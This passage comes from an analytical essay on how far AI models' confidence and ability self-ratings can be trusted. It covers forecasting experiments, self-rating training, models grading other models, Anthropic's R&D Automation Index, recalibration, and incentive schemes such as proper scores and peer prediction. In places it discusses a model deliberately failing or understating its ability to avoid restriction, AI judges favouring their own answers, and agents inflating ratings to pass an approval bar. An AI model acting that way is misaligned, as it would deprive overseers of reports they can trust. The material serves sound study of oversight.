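Model A may also predict its own behaviour better than model B does because B's guesses about A lean towards what B itself would do. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald, 2025) addressed this by using observers that closely resembled the model under study. It asked 21 open models about grammar and about which word was likely to come next, then compared their replies with their token probabilities. A model's replies matched its own probabilities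 no better than would be expected of replies from a very similar model. But these models had not been trained to predict themselves, so the result doesn't rule out that they could learn to.

The comparison with an observer is just as important for probes. Ghosh and colleagues' probes, applied only 5% of the way through a network's layers, could often predict whether its answers to a factual question would disagree. This may not mean that the network represents its own uncertainty that early, because in 9 of 11 combinations of model and factual test, a program that only counted the words in the question predicted the disagreement at least as well as the early probe. In deeper layers, the best probe beat the word counter in all 11, although choosing the best of 21 depths gives the probe an advantage.

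We can test whether a confidence rating reflects self-knowledge without settling whether models introspect. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence helps predict whether it will abstain, even after accounting for token probability. Stated confidence would count as self-knowledge if another model, trained on the same record of abstentions, couldn't predict them as well. The same standard applies to explanations. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Harry Mayne and colleagues (2026) as showing that a model's explanations of its answers can help others predict its behaviour. Those explanations are evidence of self-knowledge to the extent that they help more than explanations written by an informed observer.

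## Models' ratings of their own and other models' abilities

Someone deciding whether to give a model a job needs a rating of its ability before the work starts. A confidence rating attached to a finished answer comes too late for that decision. The ability rating could be a general description, such as "I am an expert programmer", or a specific prediction, such as "I will pass this test suite with probability 0.6".

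If a model says its code has a 60% chance of passing a test suite, anyone can score the claim by running the tests. Its Brier score is 0.16 if the code passes and 0.36 if it fails. A model's claim to be an expert can't be scored, like an applicant's "8 out of 10" for payroll, because even an expert may fail a particular suite. In training, a reward for accuracy can affect only claims that might turn out wrong, so only the text a model learned to imitate and the reactions of people and reward models can shape how often it calls itself an expert.

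### What the rating is about

A language model's ability can depend on the tools it is given, so it is less obvious than with a job applicant whether the ability belongs to the model alone. The same model may fail a programming task when it can only write text, and pass when it can run its code and read the error messages. The program that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it is called a scaffold. For the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, researchers ran each model in the strongest commercial scaffold for its family, so that missing tools would not hide what it could do.

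The meaning of "I can solve this" depends just as much on how many attempts the model gets and how many must succeed. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts. With five attempts, the claim is probably true if one success is enough (the chance is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%), but probably false if at least three are required (16%).

Developers also replace the model behind a product, sometimes without changing the product's name. A model's pretraining text was written before the model existed, so anything in it about language models' abilities describes earlier models.

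A rating that leaves out the tools, prompt, number of attempts and model version therefore doesn't refer to one specific ability. Even with perfect honesty, a model could not give one correct answer to "how good are you at programming?", because the probability of success is undefined until those conditions are specified. A rating could be right or wrong if it stated, for example, that a named version has a 60% chance of passing a named test suite in one attempt with a Python interpreter.

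### Forecasting success on coding tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their probability of success on each of 1,140 short Python tasks. The models attempted the tasks in a separate run. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning, because a model that reasons first could solve the task before giving its forecast.

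Every model overestimated its success rate, but most gave higher forecasts, on average, to tasks they could do than to tasks they couldn't. More capable Llama and GPT models were no less overconfident than less capable ones, and no better at telling the two kinds of task apart. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose. Their ability to tell the tasks apart seemed to improve too, although most were still worse at it than several Llama and GPT models.

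In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine work contracts in a row, each for one coding task. Accepting a contract earned $1 if the model succeeded and cost $1 if it failed. The tasks were chosen so that a model had an even chance of being able to do each one. On average, a model would therefore earn nothing by accepting every contract, and 50 cents per contract offered by accepting only those it could complete. Before each decision, the model stated its chance of success. It could still see its earlier contracts and their outcomes.

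Experience of failure helped some models but not others. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. But its forecasts were still much too high, and they got no better at distinguishing the tasks it could do from those it couldn't.

A model can earn more from the same forecasts by refusing more contracts. Suppose a model can complete 50 of 100 contracts, gaining $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. If it accepts all 100, it makes no profit. If it accepts only the 50 with the highest forecasts, and can complete 30 of them, it makes $10. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 improved in much the same way. Every model's average forecast stayed above 50%, even after repeated failures.

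Barkan and colleagues used each model's forecasts and decisions to estimate how heavily it weighed losses against gains. Given those weights, the models' decisions were close to the best they could have made if their forecasts had been right. The researchers conclude that the models chose fairly rationally but did badly because their forecasts were too optimistic.

This finding is weaker than it sounds, because the weights came from the same decisions they help to explain. If a contract can gain or lose one dollar, a model that maximised expected money would accept it whenever the chance of success was above 50%. Suppose a model refuses contracts that it rates just below 75%. It may weigh a lost dollar three times as heavily as a gained one, or it may decide using an internal estimate of about 50%, which it overstates by 25 points when asked for a number. Its choices would be the same in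 both cases, much as two raters with different beliefs and different uses for money can rank every bet the same way.

Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated forecast may differ from whatever guides its decision, but they reply that the forecasts strongly predicted the decisions. That is good evidence that the forecasts are informative about what the model will do, though forecasts that were always 25 points too high would predict the decisions equally well.

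The models that learned to refuse contracts also differed from those in the penalty experiment, which kept answering almost every question, however large the penalty for a wrong answer. A model's earlier losses in the same conversation may affect its choices more than a stated penalty does. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so this is only a guess.

### Forecasts during a long task

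Barkan and colleagues expected models' forecasts of their own success to improve once work on a task was under way. They tested ten models on 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software projects. A model could make up to 70 tool calls per task, such as opening a file or running a test. After each call, it stated the probability that it would eventually succeed.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. At first, the Sonnet models' confidence rose faster on tasks they went on to complete than on tasks they went on to fail, so the gap between the two widened. Later, their confidence on the failed tasks caught up, and their final forecasts distinguished successes from failures less well than their initial ones. Several Sonnet models distinguished them much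 better when the researchers asked them to reflect on the work they had submitted.

Most of the OpenAI models got better at sorting as they went. Models that reasoned at length before each step did no better than the others. This surprised the researchers, who had expected training models to reason this way to encourage them to notice when they were going wrong.

An overseer can't interpret an 80% rating given after five tool calls the same way as one given after sixty, even when the task, model and payoff are the same. Someone with the records could base a correction on both the rating and the step at which the model gave it. They would need to measure the size of the correction again for newer models, since the most recent ones in these experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

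The Self-Execution Benchmark, which Elon Ezra, Ariel Weizman and Amos Azaria published in 2025, includes questions that require a model to predict things other than its success on a task, such as whether it will refuse a request or find a question hard. Models generally did poorly, and larger ones were not consistently better. The benchmark's name refers to the fact that a model cannot run itself on a question before predicting what will happen.

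### Training the self-rating changes the ability

If models overrate themselves, a developer can train them on a record of their own performance. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, did this with six open models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Before answering a question, each model had to choose whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system.

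To find out which choice was right, the researchers had each original model attempt every training question five times. They labelled a maths question "self-solve" if at least one answer was correct. For science questions, they required at least three correct answers because the questions were multiple choice and so easier to guess.

They then compared two ways of training on these labels. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy either the label alone or the label with a written rationale. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own rationale and choice, then gains a point if the choice matches the label and loses one if it doesn't.

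Under that reward, the model does best to choose "self-solve" whenever that label is more likely than not to apply. For a maths question, this happens once a single attempt succeeds about 13% of the time, because the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.87⁵, or about one half. For a science question, a single attempt must succeed half the time. The same choice, trained with the same reward, therefore indicates very different abilities in the two subjects.

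The table gives results for two of the models. "Match" averages how well a model identifies the questions it can solve and the ones it can't, where 1 is perfect. A model that can solve four questions in five and always chooses "self-solve" would score 0.44. "Ability kept" is performance on the questions themselves, relative to the original model.

| Training | Qwen3-4B, maths: match | Ability kept | Qwen3-14B, science: match | Ability kept |
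|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% | 0.45 | 100% |
| Copying bare labels | 0.41 | 13.3% | 0.20 | 6.7% |
| Copying labels with the model's own rationales | 0.65 | 95.0% | 0.61 | 92.5% |
| Copying labels with a stronger model's rationales | 0.64 | 96.4% | 0.60 | 95.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 100.7% | 0.57 | 100.3% |

Most of the models lost much of their ability when they learned to copy bare labels. On average they kept only a third of it in maths and a fifth in science. The labels were then wrong, because they described what a model could do before training. Suppose a model could originally solve 80 questions out of 100 and learned to name exactly those 80, but could solve only 10 of them after training. It would agree perfectly with its labels and be wrong about 70 questions. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing every model again after training and scoring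 its choices against what it could then do.

Even when a model keeps its ability and its overall rate looks plausible, it can judge individual questions poorly. After training with a stronger model's rationales, Qwen3-4B chose "self-solve" for 82.4% of maths questions and could solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its individual choices were right, fewer than if it had chosen "self-solve" every time. After reinforcement learning, 87.8% of its choices were right.

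Reinforcement learning was clearly the best method in maths, even against versions of supervised training designed to preserve ability. The practical gain was considerable, because Qwen3-4B's choice before answering took only about 150 tokens and was about as good a guide as generating five full answers and measuring how far they agreed (0.80 against 0.78). In science, reinforcement learning's lead was small, and for the largest model it was slightly worse than copying labels with rationales.

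Yang and colleagues kept the original labels throughout training. This leaves the labels slightly out of date but removes an incentive for the model to fail deliberately. If a developer kept measuring the model's current ability and rewarded agreement with the latest result, the model could get the maximum reward by failing every question and always delegating. Rewarding only accurate confidence creates the same incentive. A model may also have reason to appear less able than it is, for instance if a high rating would lead its developer to restrict it.

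### Models that rate other models

Developers often have a model grade the work of other models, because human grading is slow and expensive. The grader is not competing for a job, but it may still favour answers like its own. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that models could often tell their own summaries from those of other models and people. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own text better, the models also preferred it more strongly.

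A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better than its rivals'. In 2025, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues separated this deserved preference from bias by using maths, factual and programming questions with known answers. Much of the preference that strong models showed for their own answers was deserved. But when a model had answered wrongly, it still tended to favour its wrong answer over a rival's right one, and this tendency was more pronounced in the stronger models. Reasoning at length before judging reduced it.

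A model that favours its own answers when judging can change which model ranks first, whereas a manager who is equally generous to all her staff leaves their order unchanged. If the model favours itself mainly when its answers are wrong, a reader who doesn't know the right answers can't tell which scores to correct.

An impartial judge can also miss important flaws. The Center for AI Safety describes a fake 3D model that looked right in the finished image. Spotting the fake required opening the project file and inspecting the geometry, which an AI judge won't do if it can't reliably operate the software. The same page cites GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, in which an automated grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

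Researchers can easily test whether a model's scores for another model depend on what the scores will be used to decide. They can show the judge the same answers twice and change only one sentence, which says either that a low score will lead to the other model being retrained or that it will have no consequences. Any average difference between the scores must come from that sentence. Managers give subordinates higher ratings when pay depends on them. Models might do the same, even if they have nothing to gain, because they learned from what people write. The audit experiment described earlier suggests that the wording would matter, since models adapted to an audit rule far more readily when the prompt listed what each report would earn.

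### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic has begun to publish its models' ratings of other models' work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, includes a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the models that made the ratings used internal records such as Slack messages.

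The research group Epoch AI developed the scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI R&D at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. It put more than 90% at AL3 or AL4 and none at AL5.

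These definitions matter because the words ordinarily suggest something else. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote for Bloomberg that Claude leads 26% of the work and collaborates on about 90%. A reader who took these as two separate levels would get a total of 116%. Someone who hears that Claude "leads" a quarter of Anthropic's research may also imagine it deciding what to study, which belongs at AL5.

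The 26% AL4 share is also sensitive to small errors by the judge, because so much of the work is at AL3, one level below. If 90% of the work is at AL3 or AL4 and the judge wrongly rates one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4, the true AL4 share is 19%. If it wrongly rates one in five, the true share is 10%. The low figure for February is some evidence against such leniency, because a judge that wrongly raised a tenth of AL3 tasks would have put well over 1% of the work at AL4 then too, provided that AL3 work was already common. This argument assumes that the judge and the kind of records were the same in both months. If Claude wrote more of the records in August, the judge was increasingly reading Claude's own account of what it had done.

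Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standard methods and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The company also expects the numbers to change if AI companies agree to slow down.

It is unclear whether Anthropic benefits from a high figure on the index. A high figure could impress investors and support the call for a slower pace that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the same month, but it could also alarm governments and the public. Readers therefore can't be sure whether to adjust the figure up or down.

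An independent group could check the index by having people rate a random sample of the same records without seeing the models' ratings. About 300 tasks would be enough to estimate a share near 26% to within five percentage points. Using another company's model as the judge would cost less and avoid the risk of Claude favouring its own style, though that model might make some of the same mistakes.

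Comparing ratings with records that no model wrote would also help. Anthropic made a similar comparison in its economic research on Claude Code, its programming tool. A model classified the work in each session from the transcript, and the researchers checked its classifications against automatically recorded data. More than 90% of the sessions classified as creating or modifying code contained changes to code. This supports the label for those sessions but doesn't show how many other sessions with code changes the model classified as something else. A log of changed lines also doesn't show whether Claude led the work or followed close instructions.

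An evaluator could check the ratings most directly by taking tasks that the index puts at AL4, giving Claude the high-level prompt again, and seeing whether it completes most of the work without further help, as the definition of AL4 says. The rating would then be a forecast that could turn out to be wrong, like the one about the test suite.

Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to its own risk-assessment teams', and to have them monitor figures such as the index. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that public evidence about the automation of AI research currently depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

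METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's survey of staff views on the models provided little evidence about the level of risk (METR, 2026). This was partly because of the small sample, the survey's framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

In November 2026 METR published a second review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It concerned how fast the models were improving rather than the share of work that Claude leads. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Staff who used the most capable internal model, however, estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they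 would have been without AI.

The two figures can both be right. If half of the work behind a new model went 12 times as fast and the other half no faster, the whole would take 1/2 + 1/24 of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.8. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the staff's numbers as very weak evidence, because people had answered informal polls with little effort and because individual gains don't add up to a faster company. The staff's estimates may therefore have been too high. However, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration.

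Outside review doesn't always let the public check a number. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose the cuts. Readers therefore know what an independent group concluded, but they have to trust its judgement. An outside check of the index would have the same limitation unless the evaluators could publish how often they disagreed with Claude's ratings.

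## Recovering a usable meaning

The easiest way to repair a rating is recalibration, which leaves the rater unchanged and replaces each reported number with the success rate observed for it in past data. Suppose the overseer in the software example has records of 200 changes that agents rated at 70%, and 110 of them worked. He can then read the next 70% rating as 55%. He needs only past reports and their outcomes, so he can use this method on a model whose workings he can't see.

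### Fitting a correction to past outcomes

The overseer's calculation is a simple case of binning. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes this method, which divides the scale into intervals and assigns each report the success rate of past reports in the same interval. Binning requires no assumptions about how raters distort their numbers, but it needs a lot of data. With 20 past reports in an interval, a true success rate of 55% will often be measured as 45% or 65%.

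Other methods fit one curve to all the records. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every report by a single number, the temperature. A report of 90% has odds of 9 to 1. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, which gives 3 to 1, or 75%. Kumaran and colleagues used this method when they divided GPT-4o's log-odds by 4.1. Platt scaling rescales the log-odds in the same way and then adds a constant. In the same example, adding −1.1 would divide the 3 to 1 odds by three, so the report of 90% would become 50%.

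The constant matters because temperature scaling can't move a report across 50%, so it can't fully correct a model that always states high confidence and is usually wrong. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven open models on two sets of multiple-choice questions and found this limit in eight of the 22 pairings of model and question set. Gemma 3 1B, for example, answered 25.5% of the science questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.69. The best temperature reduced the error only to 0.26, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.03.

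A medical model in *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) never stated a confidence below 90%. The log-odds of its stated confidence summed to more over its wrong answers than over its right ones, so the fitted temperature rose to 200, the highest value allowed. At that temperature, every rating from 90% to 100% is converted to between 50% and 52%.

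Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling surprisingly effective for programs that classify images and documents, but it does worse on the confidence of language models. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) ranks it last of four methods and Platt scaling first. In the same study, isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the records, was unstable when there were few records. With more data, binning and isotonic regression came within 0.03 of Platt scaling's calibration error in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026). The largest comparison is *CalArena*, by Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026). Smooth curves did better than binning across its nearly 2,000 experiments, but its models classified images and tables of data.

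A curve that always rises leaves the order of the reports unchanged, so it can't help anyone decide which answers to check first. After Platt scaling, Gemma 3 1B's ratings are very well calibrated. But a right answer has only a 52% chance of a higher rating than a wrong one, so the corrected number is close to 25% for almost every answer. Isotonic regression can even lose information, because each flat step in its fitted curve gives several different reports the same value. In Shen's experiments, it reduced the number of distinct values from an average of 20 to about five.

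### When the payoff changes

All these methods assume that new cases resemble the old ones. A change in the rater's incentives breaks this assumption even if the tasks stay the same.

With the bar at 70%, changes rated 70% worked 55% of the time under the larger reward for approval (0.09 times the weight on accuracy) and 60% of the time under the smaller one (0.04 times). An overseer who learned to correct the ratings under the larger reward would underestimate the success rate by five points under the smaller one. Overestimating it is probably an easier mistake to make. A company may test a model when nothing depends on its ratings, find that changes rated 70% work 70% of the time, and then train the model with a reward for approval. If that reward were the larger one, anyone who still took a 70% rating at face value would overestimate the success rate by 15 points.

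Neither correction distinguishes between agents that hold different credences but all report 70%. Under the larger prize, reading 70% as 55% lowers the average Brier score of these reports by 0.15², or 0.0225. Knowing each agent's credence would lower it by a further 0.0075, but the reports no longer contain that information.

The correction can also stop working if the overseer bases his decisions on it. Suppose he announces that he will approve any change whose corrected rating is at least 40%, his break-even point. In his records, reports of about 40% were honest, so he starts to approve them. Every agent with a credence between 10% and 40% now reports 40%, and those changes work only 25% of the time. He then has to revise the correction, and the agents will adapt to the revision too if training continues.

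Even when the payoff stays the same, a correction fitted to one set of questions may not work on another. For one seven-billion-parameter model, Shen found that the best temperature was 0.97 on school science questions and 8.94 on questions designed around popular misconceptions. The first temperature changes a 90% rating to 91%, and the second changes it to 56%.

A good calibration record also doesn't prove that a rater reports what she believes. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies forecasters whose credibility depends on calibration. They can't shift their forecasts up or down without being caught, but they can replace several different forecasts with their average. An agent does this when it rates every change at the average success rate so that all the changes pass the threshold.

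### Taking the decision away from the rater

The overseer can also remove the reason to exaggerate instead of correcting the exaggeration. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that if approval doesn't depend on the report, a strictly proper score makes honesty the best choice again. This restores the whole scale, so agents that used to report the same number can be told apart. But the overseer then can't use the report to decide which changes to let through.

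He can avoid this by having one party propose the change and another, with nothing to gain from approval, rate it. The rater may know less than the proposer, but it doesn't need to know much. In the software example, perfect knowledge of the credences was worth £9.00 per change, and approving everything was worth £5.00. An honest rater who could tell only whether a change had a better than even chance of working would be worth £8.75.

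A separate model may be able to judge whether an answer is right as well as the model that gave it. When Damani and colleagues had a second model supply the confidence, it was slightly worse than the answering model at separating right answers from wrong ones on HotpotQA and better in maths. A developer can reward such a model solely for accurate ratings. Using another copy of the model that proposed the change would be riskier, since the copy would share any habit of exaggeration learned in training.

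Human raters with no stake in the result are hard to find. Managers give generous ratings to the subordinates they have to work with, and employers' private scores for freelancers began to rise as soon as the website published averages of them. Separating ratings from decisions works only while raters believe that their ratings won't affect the decision.

If nobody else can supply the number, the overseer can pay the rater to offset what she gains from the decision, as Boutilier proposed for the forecaster with the kickback. To set the payment, the overseer has to know the size of her stake.

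### Sometimes taking the worse option

Scores can also distort reports when the rater doesn't care about the decision, because nobody sees how the rejected option would have turned out. The expert who rated project A at 60% and project B at 20% gained by understating A's chances, since B's failure was easier to predict. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show how to prevent this. The manager must give every option some probability of being chosen, then divide the score for the option he takes by that option's probability.

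Say he funds the higher-rated project with a probability of 90% and the other with 10%. If the expert is honest, her forecast for A earns 76p on average whenever he scores it, and her forecast for B earns 84p. Dividing by the probabilities makes her expected total

0.9 × (0.76/0.9) + 0.1 × (0.84/0.1) = 1.60,

the same as if he funded and scored both. If she rates A at 10% instead, he will usually fund B, but her total falls to £1.35. She no longer gains by steering him towards the easier forecast.

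This requires the manager to fund the worse project one time in ten. If a success is worth £1,000, this costs him an average of £40 per decision. Funding the worse project only one time in a hundred would reduce that cost to £4, but he would then have to multiply its score by 100, so a single forecast could cost him up to £100 instead of £10. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, an earlier paper by the same four researchers, proves that the largest possible payment grows without limit as the randomness shrinks. A risk-averse expert would also want to hedge against such rare, large payments.

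Experts must also believe that the manager would really fund the worse project. In the earlier paper's example, a manager choosing between two software developers would have to be willing to hire the slower one, which the paper calls "simply not credible behavior". If the manager needs only a decision, he can ask the expert for a recommendation and pay her if the chosen project succeeds. She then recommends A, and he never has to fund the worse project, but he doesn't learn either project's probability of success.

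Chen and colleagues assume that the expert has no stake in the decision, and randomising the decision does little to remove such a stake. Suppose the overseer in the software example ignores the report one time in ten and decides by coin toss. Reporting at least the required 70% then raises an agent's chance of approval by 90 percentage points instead of 100. Agents with credences between 41.5% and 70% still report 70%, whereas without the coin toss that range started at 40%.

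Making some decisions at random gives the person using the ratings information that would otherwise be missing. A manager who hires only applicants who rate themselves above 70% can't find out how the others would have done. Also hiring a random tenth of the others lets the manager check low ratings, as well as high ones, against performance.

### How many outcomes to check

Anyone who corrects or scores ratings needs outcomes, and checking them may cost time and money. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that is large enough whatever the true success rate is. If the overseer checks n independent, randomly chosen cases, the chance that the observed rate is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). To be within 0.05 with 95% confidence, he needs

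n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 738,

or about 740 cases. For a success rate near 55%, the usual approximation with a bell curve gives about 380, so the guarantee roughly doubles the work.

He needs that many cases for each number he wants to interpret, so ten intervals would take about 7,400. To find out whether a rating of 70% currently means 55% or 60%, he has to be within 2.5 points. Halving the margin quadruples the sample for that rating to about 2,950.

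When the sample is small, even a good model can fail to qualify to answer without a human. Shen used 200 questions to decide when a model could answer alone, and required 95% confidence that no more than a set share of those answers would be wrong. With a limit of 20%, only three of the 22 combinations of model and test passed. None passed with a limit of 10%, although the best model got only about 8% of the science questions wrong. An error rate of 8% on 200 questions is not enough to meet the 10% limit with 95% confidence, because a model with a true error rate of 11% would make 16 or fewer errors about one time in ten.

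Checking only some of the cases also weakens the incentive to be accurate. If the overseer scores one change in ten and keeps the penalty the same, an agent expects to lose a tenth as much by exaggerating. The ratio of the prize to the weight on accuracy rises from 0.09 to 0.9, and no bar can keep out all the bad changes. The overseer can restore the original incentive by multiplying the penalty by ten.

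The chance of an audit shouldn't depend on the report, because the rater could then avoid audits by changing the number, as in the audits of language models' explanations. If the overseer audited a change rated r with probability r, an agent with a credence of 60% would lose 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.144 on average by reporting honestly, but nothing by reporting zero. If the overseer audits every report with the same probability, the agent's expected loss is again lowest when it reports honestly.

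He may have good reasons to audit high ratings more often, since those changes go through without review. He can do so if he divides each penalty by the chance of an audit at that rating and never lets that chance fall to zero. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will neglect the questions that are less likely to be marked, unless those questions count for proportionally more when marked.

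The overseer must also choose at random which changes to check among those with the same rating. If he learns about failures only from complaints, his records will omit failures that nobody noticed, and changes at every rating will seem to fail less often than they do.

Readers can detect some distortions before any outcomes are known. If the bar is 70% and credences are evenly spread, 30% of all reports are exactly 70% and none fall between 40% and 70%. Lovén and Tarkoma note that a reader who knows roughly what honest reports would look like can detect such a pile-up from the shape of the distribution. The reader can't detect that everyone added five points, because the reports would look the same if the changes had been a little better.

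### Comparing scales with vignettes

Outcomes can't show whether a rating such as "I am good at payroll, 8 out of 10" is correct. In 2004, Gary King and colleagues proposed having people also rate short descriptions of fictional people, called anchoring vignettes, to measure how each person uses the scale. In their best-known example, people in China reported having more say in their government than people in Mexico did. The order reversed when the researchers compared each self-rating with the same person's ratings of the vignettes.

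An employer could describe three payroll clerks. Anna needs a colleague's help every month, Ben works alone but makes an error in most months, and Carla works alone without errors. Two applicants then rate the clerks and themselves.

| | Anna | Ben | Carla | Self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 5 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Second applicant | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The first applicant gives herself the higher number but places herself between Ben and Carla. The second places himself above Carla. Three vignettes give seven possible positions: below Anna, level with her, between her and Ben, and so on, up to above Carla. The first applicant is in the fifth position and the second is in the seventh. The employer can compare these positions even though the applicants used the scale differently.

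This works only if everyone understands the descriptions in the same way and applies the same standards to themselves as to the clerks. Concrete descriptions help with the first condition. According to *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026), earlier survey research found that descriptions of behaviour produce more consistent answers than abstract labels. Concrete descriptions also worked better than formal survey language in the paper's own experiments, in which a program matched language models' written answers to points on a scale.

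The second condition can fail even when nobody has anything to gain. In Exley and Kessler's experiments, men and women gave nearly identical ratings to another worker with the same score as theirs, but women rated themselves lower than men did. Adjusting the ratings with vignettes would not have removed that gap, and a reader might have mistaken it for a real difference in how well people thought they had done.

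Incentives make the problem worse. An applicant who knows how the employer will use the answers can give Carla a 5 and herself a 10. The vignettes correct for differences in how people use a scale, so they work best in surveys where respondents don't care about the result.

### Paying for answers without knowing the truth

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, gives people a reason to report an opinion honestly even when nobody can check it. Each person answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. People earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. A second payment, based on the logarithmic score, rewards accurate predictions.

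Suppose you ask 100 colleagues whether Dana's work is excellent. They all know that either 60% or 20% of them privately think so, and they consider the two cases equally likely. A colleague who admires Dana's work treats her own opinion as evidence for the first case. By Bayes' rule, she gives that case a probability of 75% and predicts that 50% will say yes. A colleague who doesn't admire the work gives the first case a probability of one third and predicts that 33% will say yes.

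If everyone is honest and 60% say yes, the average prediction of that share is 42.5% (a geometric mean, found by averaging logarithms). "Yes" is more common than predicted, so it earns ln(0.6/0.425), or 0.34, while "no" earns −0.34. If 20% say yes, "yes" earns −0.59 and "no" earns 0.24. A colleague's expected payment for each answer is the average of its payments in the two cases, weighted by how likely the colleague thinks each case is.

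| | Expects from "yes" | Expects from "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague who thinks the work is excellent | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| Colleague who doesn't | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both do better by telling the truth, because each expects their own opinion to be more common than the group predicts. People who don't share an opinion underestimate how common it is.

The method requires a large group whose members start from the same beliefs and differ only in their private opinions. It also requires that they don't care about the consequences of their answers. Colleagues who want Dana promoted will still say yes if the promotion is worth more to them than the payment.

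Peer prediction, a related method that Nolan Miller and colleagues published in 2005, doesn't ask people for predictions, but the person running it has to know what each opinion implies about the others. In the example, the manager would treat a "yes" as a forecast of 50% that a randomly chosen colleague says yes, and a "no" as a forecast of 33%. He would then penalize each person by the Brier score of that forecast. A colleague who admires Dana's work expects a penalty of 0.25 for saying yes and 0.28 for saying no, as long as the others are honest.

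But the others may not be honest. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that peer prediction has uninformative equilibria that can reward people at least as well as honesty does. If all 100 colleagues say no, each gets a penalty of 0.33², or 0.11, and anyone who switches to yes gets a penalty of 0.25. The average penalty under honest reporting would be 0.23, so the colleagues all do better if they ignore Dana's work and say no.

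Prelec's method reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. If everyone agrees to say yes and to predict that everyone will, they all score zero. Honest people also score zero on average when the two payments have equal weight, because the scores then always add up to zero. The group would also earn the same if everyone swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", as the players in Lewis's signalling game could.

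*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used Prelec's score as a training reward to make a language model less likely to agree with whatever a user believes. The model answered true-or-false questions while a user pressed for one answer. A batch of the model's responses to the same question served as the group, and each response included a prediction of how the batch would answer. After training, the model reversed 4% of its answers under pressure, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training on the correct answers worked about equally well.

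The incentive for honesty may not have produced this result. A simpler method that gives larger rewards for rarer answers and requires no prediction also worked, while two variants designed to make honesty an equilibrium in small groups didn't. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the bonus for rare answers was responsible, but they compared only four methods on one set of questions. They also rewarded answers rather than stated confidence, so their study doesn't show whether the method would improve confidence ratings.

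Samples from one model are not well suited to this purpose because they tend to share the same mistakes. Prelec's score measures what respondents believe, so if they all believe something false, it gives them no reason to say otherwise. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proves that peer prediction can still reward honesty when participants start from different beliefs, if the pool is large and diverse. Samples from a single model don't meet the diversity condition, however many are drawn.

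### Matching the repair to the use

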